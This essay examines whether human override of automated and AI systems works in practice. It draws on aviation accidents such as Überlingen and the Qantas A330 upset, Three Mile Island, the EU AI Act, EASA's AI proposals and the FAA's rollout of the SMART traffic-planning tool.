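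The evidence on whether operators keep the skills they need to override automation is mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Overriding depends heavily on such thinking skills. For learned components, the closest evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain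 some of the fall.

| Setting | Do all five premises hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of cooling in a data centre | Usually | The process is slow, staff have separate readings, and a conventional controller can take over |
| Reactor with a slow cooling fault | Yes, if the alarm has its own sensor and operators practise | The technician has 15 minutes before the trip |
| Reactor when the optimiser shuts the valve | No | The technician has too little time |
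| Self-driving test car with a safety driver | No | Hours pass without an event, and then the driver has seconds |
| AI advice on routes hours before departure | Possibly | There is time, but the reviewer may have no information except the AI's |

The premises are most likely to all be true in slow processes with a safe fallback, where operators have their own information and practice regularly. Mistakes in these settings also usually do the least harm.

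### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

The override argument also depends on the person's decision being better than the machine's. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, the standard collision-avoidance system for airliners. The two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

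| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

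The Tupolev's crew discussed the conflicting orders and followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller had noticed the conflict late. He was working at two radar positions while his colleague rested, and his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines were off for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but could not reach him. His screen did not show what TCAS had ordered, so he unknowingly repeated an instruction that had become dangerous.

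Either order would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same source. TCAS was sending the aircraft in opposite directions, and if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would have taken it about 1,100 feet below. The accident is therefore weak evidence that machines decide better than people, but much stronger evidence that somebody must settle in advance whose order comes first, because two crews cannot negotiate that in 36 seconds. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the international rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

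ICAO tightened its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Some Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can disconnect it.

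The rule gives priority to a narrow, extensively tested machine. Engineers programmed TCAS to a public standard and tested its logic on a very large number of simulated encounters. It deals with one hazard, gives only vertical orders and gets its data directly from the other aircraft. A learned system that proposed turns, climbs and speed changes from camera images would have few of these advantages. To give it the same priority, a regulator would need similar evidence about its errors and a way to ensure that the other aircraft made a compatible maneuver.

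### Trips that operators may not defeat

Chemical plants have a similar rule for trips. The reactor's technician may shut off the feed at any time, but she may not stop the trip from doing so at 160 °C. IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires locks or passwords on any switch that bypasses such a system. If a fitter needs to bypass a trip to test it, the bypass must be authorized, and the plant must have a substitute safeguard until it ends.

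The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how a human override can make a system less safe. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes, as they should have. The operators saw a high water level in one vessel, concluded that the system was too full and cut back the flow. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

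The operators had noticed the pumps, had time to think and had full authority to override them. But they misunderstood the state of the reactor, so their override caused the damage. A plant can avoid this by letting operators override only towards the safe state. The technician can then shut the reactor down on suspicion alone, and if she is wrong, the plant loses a batch.

Under such a rule, a faulty trip may shut down a healthy plant, and restarting has its own hazards. The rule also works only where the safe direction is known. At Überlingen, descending was safe for one aircraft only if the other did not also descend.

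### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Its detailed requirements match some of the five premises better than others.

| Premise | Requirement in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Notices | People can monitor the system and detect anomalies |
| Recognises | People can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias |
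| Has time | No explicit requirement, beyond effective oversight |
| Has means and authority | People can disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state |
| Has the skill | Under Article 26, organisations must assign competent, trained people with the necessary authority |

The lack of a time requirement matters most in physical systems. A supplier could give the reactor's technician a clear display, a training course and a stop button, but only five minutes for a task that takes seven. An inspector could still object that her oversight was not effective, but would have to compare the time she needs with the time she has to show it. The requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because teaching Skitka's students about such errors did not reduce the number of events they missed.

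Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not necessarily require a plant to let operators block a shutdown triggered by a learned model. Its detailed requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for a design in which operators can trigger a shutdown but not block one. No court has yet had to decide how much room that wording leaves. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force").

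Article 14 does not bind aircraft makers directly. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules, so the wording of EASA's rules will matter more for aviation than the Act's.

### What EASA has proposed

EASA responded to the Act in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. The notice covers levels 1 and 2 of the agency's scale but not level 3, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

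The proposal's initial ceiling on how critical a learned component's function may be and its ban on learning in service do not depend on an operator. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA describes these limits as deliberate boundaries within which innovation can develop. They are sensible partly because they still protect passengers when the pilot misses something.

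The proposal has no legal force yet. The public consultation closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. Until EASA finishes that work and its planned second proposal, a company can use the text to prepare but cannot show compliance with a final rule.

EASA also suggested in its September 2026 conference paper that an aviation organisation's software tools may not need formal qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". This gives organisations a reason to claim that somebody checks every output. Independence is the hardest part of the condition to meet. An engineer can verify a result by recalculating it from the original data, but not by reading the AI's summary and finding it plausible.

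EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 is guidance rather than a proposed rule. It adds level 3 operations, in which a remote supervisor depends on a data link both to notice a problem and to correct it, so one lost connection can defeat several premises of the override argument at once. If nobody is present, the override argument does not apply, and the applicant has to show that the aircraft is safe without it. The resulting safety case may be more realistic than one that relies on a nominal supervisor with thirty drones to watch.

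### Pilots' authority and the case for limited machine authority

As of November 2026, no aviation authority appears to have certified a cockpit system based on a learned component. Companies have shown prototypes, including FOR-DEC AI, which AVweb says organises information for the crew, compares options and points out uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects level 3B approvals in 2050. This is a second-hand account, and EASA's proposal already covers level 2.

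The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions and associations, wants people to remain the "sole decision-making authority", with full oversight and final responsibility. It accepts that AI can support analysis and improve efficiency, but warns regulators against wording that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work "at the current level of technological maturity". According to Halldale, the association argues that people can anticipate how a situation will develop, while an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational domain, or invent them without alerting the crew. The association therefore considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach their outputs, and wants AI to meet the same certification standards as other equipment.

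Accident history partly supports the pilots. In October 2008, false sensor readings led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The computers were responding to a stall that was not happening. The crew recovered control both times and landed in Western Australia. They could see that the nose was dropping without having foreseen the pattern of false readings, which no engineer had foreseen either.

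Those who favour giving machines limited authority argue that a person may have too little time to act. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, analysed an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed the crew can still stop on the runway, and above it they should continue. A pilot who gets the alarm well before that speed has time to judge whether it is genuine, but one who gets it a fraction of a second before may start braking too late to stop. Inagaki argued that authority should move between pilot and computer depending on the time left, and that always giving the human the final say can make the aircraft less safe.

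EASA argues that some AI applications bring a safety benefit that conventional methods could not. It also argues that systems with more risk or more authority should require more evidence. This would allow a machine to act alone on tasks where its errors do little harm.

A programmed system already has considerable authority in small aircraft. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, radio controllers and land if the pilot is incapacitated. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined aircraft in Colorado after a loss of cabin pressure. The operating company said the two pilots were conscious and had chosen to leave the system on. Autoland was serving as a backup for the pilots, who could have cancelled it.

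The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Taken literally, sole human authority would conflict with the TCAS rule, which leaves pilots one narrow exception. But the association objects to AI at its present stage, and the best examples of machine authority are all programmed systems, so they do not show that a learned component deserves the same trust. The pilots' strongest point is therefore the lack of evidence for learned components, which better evidence could answer. Their weakest is the assumption that a person who has authority over a decision is really the one making it, which is false when advice arrives too late for her to check.

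### SMART and the promise that humans decide

The FAA's traffic-planning tool SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is a current test of the override argument. Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million, and the FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes a system that combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours, days or weeks ahead. It then recommends changes to routes and schedules. The FAA's account, which Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion Across Entire US* (2026) quotes from Ars Technica, says the tool also recommends the order in which aircraft should arrive.

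FAA specialists at a 24-hour centre review SMART's recommendations and pass on those they approve. Local air traffic facilities can then accept or reject them. SMART gives no instructions to aircraft, and air traffic controllers still keep the aircraft apart. On EASA's scale, which does not apply in the United States, SMART would be level 1B because people decide whether to follow its recommendations.

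On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). By the agency's count, the tool had by then helped reroute about 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency, which the FAA bought SMART to improve, but they do not show how many recommendations were poor or how many of those a reviewer stopped.

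Officials and the supplier have mostly defended the tool by pointing to human authority. Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised at the launch that a human would always manage the airspace. Both statements concern the premise about means and authority, which was the easiest to satisfy.

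Their argument about time is also good. Duffy said in April, according to the news site Travel Tomorrow, that controllers would learn of a conflict an hour and a half to two hours ahead. With that much notice, a specialist can compare a suggested route with the weather forecast, phone the local facility and still change her mind. Controllers using SMART would have far more time than the 43 seconds at Überlingen.

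However, reviewers may have less time for each recommendation as SMART is used more widely. The 180 reroutes in the first 50 days average fewer than four a day, although reviewers presumably also saw recommendations that nobody used. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day. If SMART suggested changes to one in a hundred of them, reviewers would receive about 440 recommendations a day, or about one every three minutes. More reviewers could share the work, but a review that was careful in September could become a formality by the following summer, even if the software did not change.

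The least certain premises are that reviewers will notice a problem and that they will recognise a bad recommendation. Reviewers see every recommendation, so they can hardly overlook one. But they may not notice a problem for which SMART recommends nothing, such as a line of storms that it failed to predict. They also cannot easily recognise a bad recommendation if they see the traffic only through SMART's display. If a data stream lists six controllers for a sector that has four, the prediction and the display will both be wrong. The local supervisor can count the controllers in the room, so the local review can catch errors that the central one might miss.

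A mistake of that kind could send too many aircraft through an understaffed sector, where controllers would have to keep them apart under pressure. Controllers near the Potomac were already doing this before the 2025 collision. The mistake would not put two aircraft on a collision course, so SMART is much less dangerous than the phrase "AI air traffic control" suggests. But planning affects controllers' workload, and safe separation depends on that workload.

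Any loss of planning skill would take years to appear. Today's traffic managers learned to plan with older tools, and two months with SMART will not have eroded that skill. Their successors may learn mainly by reviewing its suggestions. They would then find it harder to plan a stormy afternoon themselves if its advice was wrong or the system was down.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, has neither endorsed nor condemned the tool. In Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the union said it could not judge the effect on its members because it had not been involved in design, testing or implementation. Its president, Nick Daniels, has described SMART as preplanning, with people still separating the aircraft. The union's lack of involvement weakens the FAA's case, because controllers know which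 recommendations would be hard to carry out and which ones a busy supervisor would approve without much scrutiny.

In a letter dated 9 October, House Democrats asked how much weight staff should give the SMART tool's recommendations, whether a controller can override one that local managers have accepted, and whether anyone records overrides (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also asked for the signed safety risk document that the FAA's safety management system would produce. They had heard that some front-line staff got only days' notice of the launch, or none. FAA and transportation officials say that testing, staff training and assessments came before the wider rollout (Davis, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*).

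The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use, but the FAA extended the system nationally on day 50. On 24 November, two dozen Democrats wrote that they had not received "any substantive information" showing that the FAA had validated the system first, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. They also cited reports, not yet confirmed, of retaliation against employees who raised concerns. The letter mentions a ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November, but the FAA has ruled out SMART as its cause (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). As members of the opposition party, the critics have a political interest in the dispute, though an engineer reviewing the change would ask for much the same documents.

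The FAA could test most of the premises cheaply. It could have reviewers work through past traffic days in a simulator, mix deliberately bad recommendations in with good ones, and measure how many of the bad ones they reject and how long they take. It could repeat the test with the number of recommendations it expects next summer, and again with SMART switched off. Rejection rates from daily use can't replace this test, because a low rate could mean either that the advice is good or that the reviewers have stopped checking it.
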